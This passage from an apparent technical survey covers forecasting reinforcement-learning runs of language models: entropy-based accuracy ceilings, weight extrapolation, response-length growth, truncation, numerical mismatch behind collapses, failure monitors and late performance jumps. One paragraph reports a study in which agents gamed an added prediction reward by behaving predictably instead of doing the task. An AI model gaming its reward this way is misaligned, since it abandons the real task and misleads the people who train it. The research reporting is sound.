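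Two measurements are enough to calculate the ceiling. Suppose accuracy is 0.30 when entropy is 0.6, and 0.40 when entropy has fallen to 0.4. Then a is 0.10/(exp(0.6) − exp(0.4)) = 0.303, b is 0.852, and the ceiling is 0.549. Measuring the second accuracy as 0.41 instead, a difference of 1 percentage point, raises the ceiling by 2.5 points to 0.574, so a forecaster should fit the formula to many measurements.

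The formula relates accuracy to entropy and doesn't include steps or GPU-hours, so a forecaster who wants to predict accuracy at a given budget must also predict the entropy at that point. A run may end long before entropy reaches zero. The formula is therefore most useful for estimating how much improvement is still possible. Even a very close fit to one run is weak evidence that entropy determines accuracy, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will be closely correlated.

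Khatri and colleagues' runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 show that entropy alone doesn't determine accuracy. The two runs had nearly the same entropy curves, but the large-batch run had better benchmark scores and a higher asymptote. If a and b were the same for both runs, the formula would predict the same accuracy whenever their entropies were equal. The constants must therefore depend on batch size, and a developer can't use entropy to choose between these two recipes without fitting each run separately. The formula may still work within a single run.

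The relation can reverse within an unstable run. In the run that Aphale and Liu started from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 between steps 50 and 200 while the pass rate fell from 0.085 to 0.020, whereas the formula with a positive a predicts that accuracy rises whenever entropy falls. The measurements aren't strictly comparable, because Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the start of the answer and used the lowest value among five test problems. Still, falling entropy can accompany either progress or collapse, so it has to be interpreted alongside a held-out pass rate.

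The choice of prompts also affects the entropy measurement. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that prompt entropy falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. A forecaster who changes the prompts partway through a run could therefore mistake the resulting shift in entropy for progress. The paper also links a larger fall in entropy to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a less accurate guide to how often it is right.

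### One dominant direction in the weights

A third approach extrapolates the weights of the model. Most of a model's weights belong to large matrices, and subtracting a matrix's starting values from its trained values gives the update, ΔW. A standard method, singular value decomposition, writes this update as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ1 × u1 × v1ᵀ + σ2 × u2 × v2ᵀ + …

Each part is made from two lists of numbers, u and v, and a strength, σ. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in u times the j-th number in v, multiplied by σ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers, but u, v and σ for one part contain only 8,193.

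Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the first part of each update, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the starting model. For models trained with reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. With supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure recovered only 2.5% on MATH500.

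The first part has the largest effect, but for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it accounted for only 19% of the update's size, so the rescaling made it about five times larger. Cai and colleagues got the best performance at about 70% of that enlarged size. This suggests that moving far enough in one direction can replace many smaller changes.

Cai and colleagues also found that this direction changes in a regular way during training, and they use this regularity in an extrapolation method called AlphaRL.

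1. Train for part of the run and save checkpoints along the way.
2. For each checkpoint and each matrix, calculate the update since the start, take its first part, and rescale it as above. Multiply u1 by the resulting strength, so that it records both the direction and the size of the change.
3. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on MATH500 and divide it by the accuracy of the fully trained model.
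4. For each matrix, find the weighted sum of the numbers in the scaled u1 that varies most closely with this relative accuracy, and fit a straight line between the two. (This is partial least squares regression with one component.)
5. Set the relative accuracy to 1, follow the line to that value, and convert the result back into a scaled u1.
6. Combine it with v1 to form a new update for each matrix, and add these updates to the starting model.

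Step 3 is a serious problem for forecasting because Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy using the run's final accuracy, which is what a forecaster wants to know. To use AlphaRL on an unfinished run, a forecaster would have to substitute an estimate, for example from a fitted reward curve. The method would then predict which weights would reach that accuracy, but it would provide no independent evidence that the run would reach it.

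The table shows the extrapolated models' average scores over six benchmarks, in percent. "Gap closed" is the share of the score difference between the partly trained and fully trained models that the extrapolation recovered. RLOO is another reinforcement-learning method that compares rollouts for the same prompt.

| Model and method | Full training | After 10%, then extrapolated | Gap closed | After 40%, then extrapolated | Gap closed |
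|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 53.4 | 40.6 → 46.5 | 46% | 46.3 → 53.3 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 51.5 | 39.4 → 43.4 | 33% | 45.3 → 49.4 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, RLOO | 50.8 | 39.9 → 43.7 | 35% | 46.4 → 48.5 | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B, DAPO | 60.9 | 47.0 → 50.0 | 22% | 54.6 → 59.2 | 73% |
| GLM-4-9B, DAPO | 60.0 | 43.6 → 48.7 | 31% | 53.9 → 58.9 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DAPO | 73.7 | 62.3 → 64.7 | 21% | 69.7 → 73.3 | 92% |
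| Llama 3 8B, DAPO | 56.8 | 40.2 → 43.7 | 21% | 51.5 → 56.8 | 99% |

Cai and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the final performance. The models extrapolated from 40% of training reached between 95% and almost 100% of the final score, but the partly trained models had already reached 87 to 95% without extrapolation. The share of the remaining improvement that the method recovered is therefore more informative. From 40% of training, it recovered about half to nearly all of that improvement. From 10%, it recovered between a fifth and a half, which is useful but far from predicting the final model.

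The close straight-line fits are much weaker evidence than these benchmark scores. Cai and colleagues report an average R² of 0.914 between the changing direction and accuracy. But each u1 contains thousands of numbers, usually far more than there are checkpoints, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can match almost any series. With 50 checkpoints and vectors of 4,096 random numbers, the same regression would give an R² of about 0.99. A high R² on the checkpoints used for fitting therefore doesn't show that the weights move in a straight line. The benchmark scores after extrapolation are a real test, and five of the six benchmarks were not used in the fit.

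Extrapolation can also overshoot the run's final result. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a simple form of poker against itself, and its MATH500 accuracy rose as well. After 60% of training, its accuracy was 68%. The extrapolated model scored 81% and the fully trained model 77%, so extrapolation produced a better model but overestimated the run's result by 4 points.

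The percentages of training in these experiments also depend on hindsight. In the mathematics runs that they trained themselves, Cai and colleagues stopped when the average reward had not improved for five consecutive steps, so they could identify the 40% point only after the run had finished. A developer in the middle of a run doesn't know when it will reach that point or what the final accuracy will be. The developer can still test the extrapolated weights with one evaluation on held-out problems, then keep them if they score higher than the current checkpoint or continue training from the saved checkpoint if they don't.

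## Predicting growth in response length

When answers grow longer during a run, each step takes more compute, as happened to Cheng and colleagues. The run can also end early if too many answers hit the length limit.

The best-known case of growth is R1-Zero, whose average response length on training prompts rose steadily over 10,400 steps, alongside accuracy, although the reward had no term for length (*DeepSeek-R1*). DeepSeek-AI concluded that the model had learned to spend more time reasoning, and many developers in early 2025 likewise took rising length as a sign of better reasoning. Later experiments showed that the loss function can cause some of this growth, whether or not the longer responses help the model solve problems.

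### Growth that helps and growth that doesn't

Some problems need long answers, and a higher length limit improved results for both R1-Zero and the models of Khatri and colleagues.

Response length can grow without any benefit. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a run in which answers kept getting longer while neither the reward nor validation accuracy improved. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), directly rewarding long answers made them much longer and left benchmark accuracy almost unchanged. The reward rescaling in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shortened answers and often gave higher accuracy than standard GRPO.

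Training a model to be brief gives an estimate of how much of its response length is dispensable. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on eight mathematics problems that it could sometimes solve. Its average response length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from a multiple-choice science test, and accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. The removed tokens, more than half of the total, had therefore contributed only a little to accuracy in mathematics.

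### The length bias in GRPO

The standard GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so each token's weight in the update is the answer's advantage divided by its length. In the earlier example with 4 correct answers out of 16, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The penalty per token is 0.00058 if that answer has 1,000 tokens, but only a quarter as large, 0.000145, if it has 4,000.

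Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers it favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger boost. They found the same division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization, the older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected score), even though the definition of PPO doesn't include it. A forecaster therefore has to check the training code, because the name of the method doesn't show whether the bias is present.

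Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. When the two methods were compared on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition mathematics, length at first increased along with the reward in both runs. Under GRPO it kept increasing after the reward's growth had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO it grew much less. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower.

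The growth that remained without the division suggests that the reward itself favoured somewhat longer answers. However, Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Khatri and colleagues average differently, dividing by the total number of tokens in all answers to a prompt, which also gives the tokens of long and short wrong answers to the same prompt equal weight.

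Fatemi and colleagues dispute this explanation, arguing that a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so the divisor alone can't determine the effect. They point instead to the special token that ends an answer. A negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including this one, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. A positive advantage has the opposite effect.

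Both explanations predict that wrong answers increase response length and correct ones reduce it. Removing the division by length would eliminate the effect it causes, but the end-token effect would persist. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that growth slowed but didn't stop, which is compatible with both effects being present.

### Reading the direction from the loss and the pass rate

If wrong answers get longer during training and correct answers get shorter, a forecaster might expect average response length to grow when most early answers are wrong and to shrink when most are right. Some evidence supports the direction of each effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

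The ratio of wrong to right answers is a much weaker predictor of length growth. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero for any mix of correct and wrong answers, so a lower pass rate doesn't give wrong answers more weight overall. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) state in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that low accuracy leads to longer answers, but add that the effect isn't very significant in GRPO because correct and wrong answers roughly balance each other.

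Published experiments with known starting pass rates agree with the simple rule only in part.

| Experiment | Pass rate at the start | Rule predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatemi and colleagues: PPO on four unsolved problems | 0% | Longer | Longer |
| Fatemi and colleagues: GRPO on four unsolved problems | 0% | Longer | Collapsed to under 80 tokens |
| Fatemi and colleagues: PPO and GRPO on three sets of four AIME problems | 16%, 25% and 38% | Longer | Shorter in every case |
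| *Anti-Length Shift*: GRPO, measured on problems the model already solved every time | 100% | Shorter | Longer |

In the GRPO run on unsolved problems, all advantages were zero, which left only the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Fatemi and colleagues think answers shrank because short ones incur a smaller penalty. Their experiments show that answers can shrink at a pass rate of 16%, but they don't show what a normal run would do, because they used very few problems and a model that already wrote long answers.

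*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) uses a setup closer to ordinary training. Answers got longer even on problems for which every rollout was correct at the start, including test problems. A group of all-correct rollouts has zero advantage, so the growth must have carried over from other prompts. Answers grew more on hard problems than on easy ones, consistent with the rule, but the pass rate on a given problem didn't determine whether its answers got longer or shorter.

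The loss function is more informative when everything else is held equal. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same vision-language model twice, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, a variant that measures and clips changes in probability for whole answers instead of single tokens. They explain that, with the clipping limits they used, GSPO discards more wrong answers than correct ones, so the correct answers dominate the update and shorten the output.

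Whether answers grow or shrink depends on the task as well as the loss. The same model's answers grew under GSPO instead of shrinking when a set of harder mathematics problems was added to the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers under standard GRPO shrank almost to nothing as the model learned to answer without reasoning.

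A more promising early measurement is the difference in length between correct and wrong answers to the same prompt. Suppose 4 correct answers average 3,000 tokens and 12 wrong ones average 4,000, for an overall mean of 3,750. If training raises the pass rate to 50% and nothing else changes, the mean falls to 3,500. If the correct answers were longer than the wrong ones, the mean would rise instead. This could explain why answers shrank in the AIME experiments despite the low pass rates. The comparison has to be within prompts because answers to hard problems tend to be both longer and more often wrong. None of these papers tests the length difference as a forecast, so it is only a plausible indicator.

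### Early slopes and chance

Extending the early trend in length is also risky, because length often changes direction. In *GeometryZero* (2025), answers from 7-billion-parameter models grew rapidly for a few steps, then shortened, then grew again. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO didn't recover after the drop. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) reports that length fell early on, as training removed excessively long reasoning, and then rose.

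Response length also depends on chance. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ran the same GRPO recipe with different random seeds for the training data, and the resulting models' average answer length ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens, a factor of 3.5. These were short LoRA runs, so longer runs may vary less, but no forecast based only on the recipe could have predicted these differences.

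Some apparent growth comes from the choice of prompts. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing prompts and plots the length of the rollouts in each training batch. Methods that favored partly solved prompts soon produced longer answers, but they also moved to harder prompts as the model improved. Harder prompts get longer answers even from an unchanged model. Measuring length on a fixed set of held-out prompts removes this effect.

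### Truncation as a warning sign

As answers get longer, more of them are truncated at the length limit. A truncated answer usually scores as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. Khatri and colleagues found that truncation rates of 10 to 15% typically destabilised training with a batch of 768 answers, and that performance didn't recover without intervention. Their initial recipe broke down at about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were truncated.

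Their stable runs had much lower rates:

| Run | Truncation rate |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard recipe | Below 5% for over 90% of training |
| Batch size 2,048 | Occasionally close to 7% |
| Token limit of about 32,000 | Briefly about 4%, then below 2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | Always below 2% |

These thresholds come from one group's set-up, and Khatri and colleagues don't report how often a high truncation rate was a false alarm or how long before the breakdown it appeared. It is also unclear how truncation destabilises training. They suggest that it reduces the number of usable answers in a batch, but losing 15% of 768 answers leaves about 650, and their recommended recipe trained successfully with 512. Which answers are lost may matter more than how many, because truncation mostly removes long attempts at hard problems.

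A modest increase in length can move a run from the safe range into the dangerous one. As an invented example, suppose that the logarithm of answer length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and the limit is 14,000 tokens. The truncation rate is the share of this distribution above the limit:

truncation rate = 1 − Φ(ln(limit/median)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a median of 6,000 tokens, ln(14,000/6,000)/0.5 is 1.69, and the rate is 4.5%. If the median rises by a quarter to 7,500, the value falls to 1.25 and the rate more than doubles to 10.6%.

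The truncation rate reaches 5% when the median length is about 6,150 tokens and 10% when it is about 7,380. If the median grows by 100 tokens every 100 steps, the rate takes about 1,200 steps to rise from 5% to 10%. The spread of lengths matters as much as the median. With σ = 0.7, the rate is already 11% at a median of 6,000 tokens. A developer should therefore estimate σ from the run's own rollouts and check whether it is changing. A plot of mean length alone may not show that the longest answers are already hitting the limit.

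Response length can settle well below the token limit, so the limit doesn't predict final length. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, answers in the Light-R1 project levelled off at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000, and those in DAPO at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000. Other projects raised the limit in stages, such as from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. Each increase immediately lowers the truncation rate but also allows further growth, so forecasters have to state which limits they assume.

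### Length penalties and interruptions

Developers can control length through the reward or by stopping the model mid-answer. A length penalty lowers the reward for long answers, so the model learns to write shorter ones. Khatri and colleagues tested a penalty that applies only to correct answers and rises linearly from 0 at 12,000 tokens to 1 point at 14,000. A correct answer normally scores +1, so with the penalty it scores 0.5 at 13,000 tokens and 0 at 14,000, still above the −1 for a wrong answer.

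This penalty does not apply to answers of up to 12,000 tokens, so a trend fitted to the early part of a run will overestimate length once many answers enter the penalised range. Other penalties affect the entire curve. Wang and colleagues describe one that penalises any deviation from a requested length. Under that penalty, the best forecast is close to the requested length, provided the model learns to follow it.

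In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), the penalty depends on how many answers in the group are correct. For a correct answer that is one standard deviation longer than the average correct answer, it is

penalty = α × (1 − exp(−α × number correct))

where α is a constant that the developer chooses. With α = 0.2, the penalty is 0.066 when 2 answers are correct and 0.16 when 8 are. The pressure towards short answers thus increases as the model improves, and a length forecast requires a forecast of the pass rate.

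With any length penalty, reward may rise simply because answers are getting shorter. A stable length curve also doesn't show how length would change without the penalty. In the audio-reasoning experiments, length stayed within a narrow band with a penalty, but without it the same objective made answers grow until their length exploded.

Forced interruption leaves the reward unchanged. The recommended recipe of Khatri and colleagues stops the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and inserts a sentence telling it to give its final answer, which can still earn the reward. An answer counts as truncated only if it fails to finish even after the interruption, so the thresholds of 5% and 10% aren't directly comparable with the share of naturally overlong answers in the example above.

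When software interrupts long reasoning, the recorded mean length understates growth. Suppose the lengths in that example are reasoning lengths and the software interrupts the model at 11,000 tokens. When the median of the uninterrupted lengths rises from 6,000 to 7,500, the share of interrupted answers rises from 11% to 22%. The recorded mean rises from about 6,400 to 7,600 tokens, whereas without interruption it would rise from 6,800 to 8,500. A forecaster should therefore log and predict the share of interrupted answers along with the mean. The forecast applies only to a model that will be interrupted in the same way when people use it.

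When Khatri and colleagues replaced interruption with the length penalty, performance didn't improve. Interruption helps a forecaster because it doesn't change what the reward measures, but a penalty lets them record the length at which the model ends a response on its own.

### Forecasting the length curve

No published study appears to have fitted a length curve to the first part of a run and tested it on the rest. For reinforcement-learning runs, the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues covers only the prediction of rewards and losses. The papers on length bias explain length curves after the fact, which is easier than predicting them.

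Until such tests exist, the baseline forecast is that length will stay at its last observed value. A developer can check whether extrapolating a trend predicts length better than this baseline on completed runs of a similar recipe, using the same fixed prompts throughout, and use the errors to set the width of the forecast range. For protecting a run, it matters more to know how much further the median length can rise before truncation reaches 10% than to have a precise length forecast. The developer can recalculate this margin at every evaluation.

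## Collapses and late jumps

A fitted sigmoid can't represent a run that collapses and loses most of its gains. It also does little to predict a late jump, in which performance stays near zero for hundreds of steps and then improves suddenly. A steep sigmoid may fit the jump afterwards, but the flat early steps hardly show when the rise will begin.

Rising truncation is one warning sign of a collapse. Runs with few truncated answers can also collapse, and several papers from 2026 trace this to a small numerical mismatch between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model on them.

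### One model, two sets of probabilities

Most training systems run the model in two programs, a fast one that generates the rollouts and another that computes the weight updates. Both load the same weights, but their token probabilities differ slightly because the programs add numbers in different orders. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order affects the total.

The rollout and training programs usually give a token almost the same probability, but there are a few exceptions. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the rollout program and as low as 0.01 in the training program, while the other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001 on average.

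Such tokens distort the importance ratio. Recipes often make several updates from one batch of answers, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. To correct for this, the software multiplies each token's advantage by the importance ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. Clipping also limits this ratio.

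The denominator of the importance ratio should be the token's probability in the rollout program, because that program sampled the token. Many recipes instead recompute it in the training program. If a token has probability 0.4 in the rollout program and 0.01 in the training program, the recomputed ratio before any update is 0.01/0.01 = 1, but the correct ratio is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. The token therefore keeps its full weight, even though it is sampled 40 times as often as the training program's probabilities imply.

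Taking the denominator from the rollout program corrects the weight, but the training and rollout programs still assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The update acts on the training program's probabilities, and the rollout program's may not change in the same way. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) checked this over the first 10 steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For 17.3% of tokens, the probability fell when the token's advantage was positive or rose when it was negative.

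The same paper has the best evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse. It introduces VeXact, a rollout program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly, and compares it with ordinary rollout software in otherwise identical runs. With the ordinary software, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both kept rising, reaching 0.753 and 0.534 respectively. VeXact is somewhat slower because it has to fix the order of its calculations.

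### How the disagreement grows

Small differences between the programs' token probabilities accumulate over an answer. For example, if each token's log probability differed by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical difference over a 1,000-token answer would be 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, or a factor of 1.4 in probability. Over 10,000 tokens it would be 1.0, or a factor of 2.7. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the resulting error in the update that grows with the square of answer length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold.

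Both programs receive the same new weights after every step, so rounding alone doesn't explain why the mismatch also grows when length is stable. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this growth to a feedback loop that begins with how the rollout program selects tokens.

Suppose two rare tokens each have a probability of 1% in the training program, but 1.2% and 0.8% in the rollout program. The errors average to zero, but the rollouts contain the first token 1.5 times as often as the second. Averaged over the tokens that appear, the rollout program's probability is therefore 4% higher than the training program's. This consistently biases the update towards making tokens with positive advantages more probable in the rollout program than in the training program, which widens the gap and strengthens the bias.

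Dong and colleagues tested this explanation on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using a run with the GSPO loss in which the mismatch had not grown abnormally. The mismatch began to grow when they raised or lowered the weight of low-probability tokens in the update, but not when they added random noise that favoured no particular tokens. In GRPO runs, multiplying each token's contribution by the correct ratio, up to a cap, slowed the growth without stopping it.

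The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that collapsed at about step 300, and found that a learning rate one tenth as high suppressed the mismatch. They hypothesize that training moves the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects. Using only a quarter of the training problems didn't make the collapse happen earlier, even though the model repeated each problem more often. A forecaster using one run to predict when another will collapse should therefore count steps, not epochs.

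### Which signals move first

Since the mismatch builds up over many steps, some logged quantity might reveal it before performance falls. The published runs disagree about which one.

| Run | What moved | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*: GRPO, recomputed denominator | KL divergence between successive versions of the model | Nearly flat for 700 steps, while reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 |
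| Same run | Gradient norm (the overall size of the update signal) | Spiked only after reward had begun to fall |
| Dong and colleagues: run with altered token weights | Mismatch between the programs | Before entropy and gradient norm |
| Zhang and colleagues: 4-billion-parameter model | Response length | Tripled near step 100, about 200 steps before the collapse |
| Same run | Mismatch between the programs | Near step 300, together with the collapse |

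The KL divergence stayed flat because, with a recomputed denominator, both probabilities in the comparison come from the training program, so it can't detect a difference from the rollout program. It did rise noticeably when the denominator came from the rollout program. A developer therefore has to log the difference between the two programs directly.

It is less clear how to summarise that difference. Dong and colleagues use the standard deviation of the ratio between the two programs' probabilities over all tokens, and say the mismatch is often the earliest sign of a collapse, but their plot of the early phase comes from a run in which they deliberately caused the problem. Zhang and colleagues average the difference over whole answers, which could hide a few extreme tokens. *LongCat-Next* counts the answers in which at least one token's probability differs by more than 0.4. A developer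 can easily log all three and watch for trends rather than single high values, because ordinary batches also contain a few extreme tokens.

Dong and colleagues saw entropy collapse in some unstable runs and surge in others, so an alarm that reacts only to falling entropy would miss the runs where it surges.

The surge in response length gave the longest warning, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often such a surge occurs without a collapse. They used it to decide when to start lowering the learning rate, at step 204 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 160 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs stayed stable, which shows that lowering the learning rate works. It doesn't show that the surge predicts collapse, because a low learning rate from the start also suppressed the mismatch.

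*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) measures how early a rule fixed in advance can warn of collapse. In its runs, agents received an additional reward for accurate predictions, which a model can earn by behaving predictably instead of doing the task. The rule raises an alarm when entropy has declined, the prediction score is at least 0.95 and length is at least 95% of its limit. These thresholds were set on four collapsed runs. The rule flagged three other runs 73, 53 and 13 steps before they collapsed, and raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

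That is a good result, but from a very small sample. A rule that catches only half of all collapses would catch three out of three one time in eight. The rule also depends on a prediction score that most runs don't have, and it targets a cause of collapse other than the mismatch. In these experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 65 and the 4-billion-parameter one at step 85, although weaker models were expected to collapse earlier.

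### Divergence without a known cause

Khatri and colleagues report that several of their GSPO runs diverged partway through training and suddenly lost performance. They looked for bugs and found none, and they couldn't explain the collapses. The run with the 8-billion-parameter model recovered after a restart from a stable checkpoint, but with Llama-4 Scout the instability returned even after repeated restarts.

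These failures are surprising given that Dong and colleagues chose GSPO for their experiment because its mismatch stayed under control. But Khatri and colleagues let the probability of a whole answer change about ten times as much before clipping, because the narrower limits had worked less well for them. Neither group tested whether this difference matters, so a forecaster can't assume that GSPO is safe or unsafe in general.

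How long a run stays stable depends on the whole recipe. The initial recipe of Khatri and colleagues broke down at about 3,500 GPU-hours. Variants lasted to about 5,000 with an upper clipping limit of 26%, 6,000 with 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer (which reduces the mismatch), and 7,000 with CISPO, a loss that caps the importance ratio but keeps every token in the update. The combined recipe ran for 100,000. All of these breakdowns came after 3,000 GPU-hours, so a stable curve up to that point is weak evidence that a new recipe will last. Completed runs of the same recipe are better evidence, and the share that diverged is a sensible starting estimate of the risk.

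### A test on 100 failed runs

Zhao and colleagues measured how often warning signs are wrong, which can't be learned from individual collapses. They drew 100 failed runs from public logs and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source. They counted a run as failed if its KL divergence blew up, its reward collapsed, its loss jumped and never recovered, or its values were no longer finite. Some of the runs were pretraining or fine-tuning on worked answers, so the results are not specific to reinforcement learning.

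Each monitor computed a risk score from a stretch covering 10% of the run's budget. The stretch ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the budget before the failure. Each healthy run was paired with a failed run and scored on the same stretch. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

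| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Boosted trees (a standard statistical classifier) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

In a run of 1,000 steps, 2% of the budget is only 20 steps. At that point, the language models wrongly gave the healthy run the higher score about a quarter of the time. The boosted trees, trained on simple statistics of the curve, did about as well. LC-PFN, the best curve fitter for predicting reward levels, was no better than guessing.

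The little signal there was came mostly from the most recent steps. With 2% of the budget left, the two GPT-5.6 models scored 0.73 to 0.74 when given the latest 10% of the run, but only 0.53 to 0.56 when given the first 10% or the settings alone. The early steps thus contained almost no information about whether a run would fail later.

In a more realistic test, each monitor could check a run at up to four points and raise one alarm, with its threshold set to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. The boosted trees caught 41% of the failures, with a 95% interval of 32 to 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%, a rule based on the gradient norm caught 30%, and Claude Opus 5 caught 29%. A simple threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but this comparison isn't fair because Zhao and colleagues had labelled 38 of the 100 runs as failures based on their KL divergence.

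These rates are too low for automatic stopping. Stopping every run at the boosted trees' alarm would have saved an average of 20% of the budget per failed run and lost an average of 17% per healthy run. With two healthy runs for each failure, the losses exceed the savings, and the two balance only if about 46% of all runs fail. If one run in ten fails, fewer than one alarm in five is correct.

An alarm is still a useful reason to inspect the run. If the developer saves checkpoints often, even a late alarm means little lost training. But restarting with unchanged settings may lead to the same collapse, as happened with Scout.

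### Why reward can stay near zero and then rise

A run that jumps late seems at first to have failed. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts that are all wrong, so training on a task that the model almost never solves depends on sampling a rare success.

How long that success takes to appear depends largely on chance. Suppose one rollout in a million is correct and each step samples 768 rollouts. The first success takes about 1,300 steps on average, but it has a 10% chance of coming within 137 steps and a 10% chance of taking more than 3,000. Because it is rare within its group, it receives a large advantage.

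Growth after the first successes can also look like a long plateau. Cheng and colleagues derived an equation for the probability u of choosing a valid strategy, in which u grows at a rate proportional to u² when it is small. If u starts at 0.1%, the rise to 1% takes 88% of the time needed to reach 90%. On an ordinary plot, that stretch looks flat and the rest looks like a jump. If u starts at 0.01%, reaching 90% takes about ten times as long.

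Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such a jump in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles in which the model writes a program for a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tapes. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen solutions before. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a pass@128 of zero, and GRPO that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress.

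Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while complete solutions stayed below 0.01% of rollouts, or fewer than one every 13 steps. Starting from a checkpoint of this warm-up, they returned to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress.

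### Whether a jump can be foreseen

A jump can still come after a pass@k of zero, as the sorting puzzles show, but the zero doesn't indicate when. If the measurement covered all 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts each, zero successes in 12,800 answers would be compatible with any success rate from zero to about 0.02%. At 0.02%, training with 768 rollouts per step would produce a success about once every six or seven steps, while at zero it would never produce one. Measuring much lower rates requires far more samples, and a warm-up or a change of prompts can alter the rate anyway.

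A pass@k above zero is more encouraging. Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, some of which it could already write correctly. With no warm-up and a reward only for complete solutions, the success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. But the starting pass rate didn't show when the jump would occur.

Partial credit is an unreliable signal because it can rise without leading to complete solutions. On a harder family of sorting puzzles, the share of passed test cases rose modestly and levelled off, much as it had on the easier family, but complete solutions stayed at zero. A forecaster looking only at partial credit would have had reason to expect a jump in both families.

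The kind of earlier training also matters. Before training the model on the first family of puzzles, Sun and colleagues trained it on one of two other families of similar difficulty. The model almost completely mastered the first family after practising recognising colour patterns, but not after practising comparing numbers. The first family also requires pattern recognition, so knowing what the tasks had in common would have been more useful for prediction than knowing their difficulty. Replaying earlier successful answers during training made the jump happen sooner, so its timing also depends on the training recipe.

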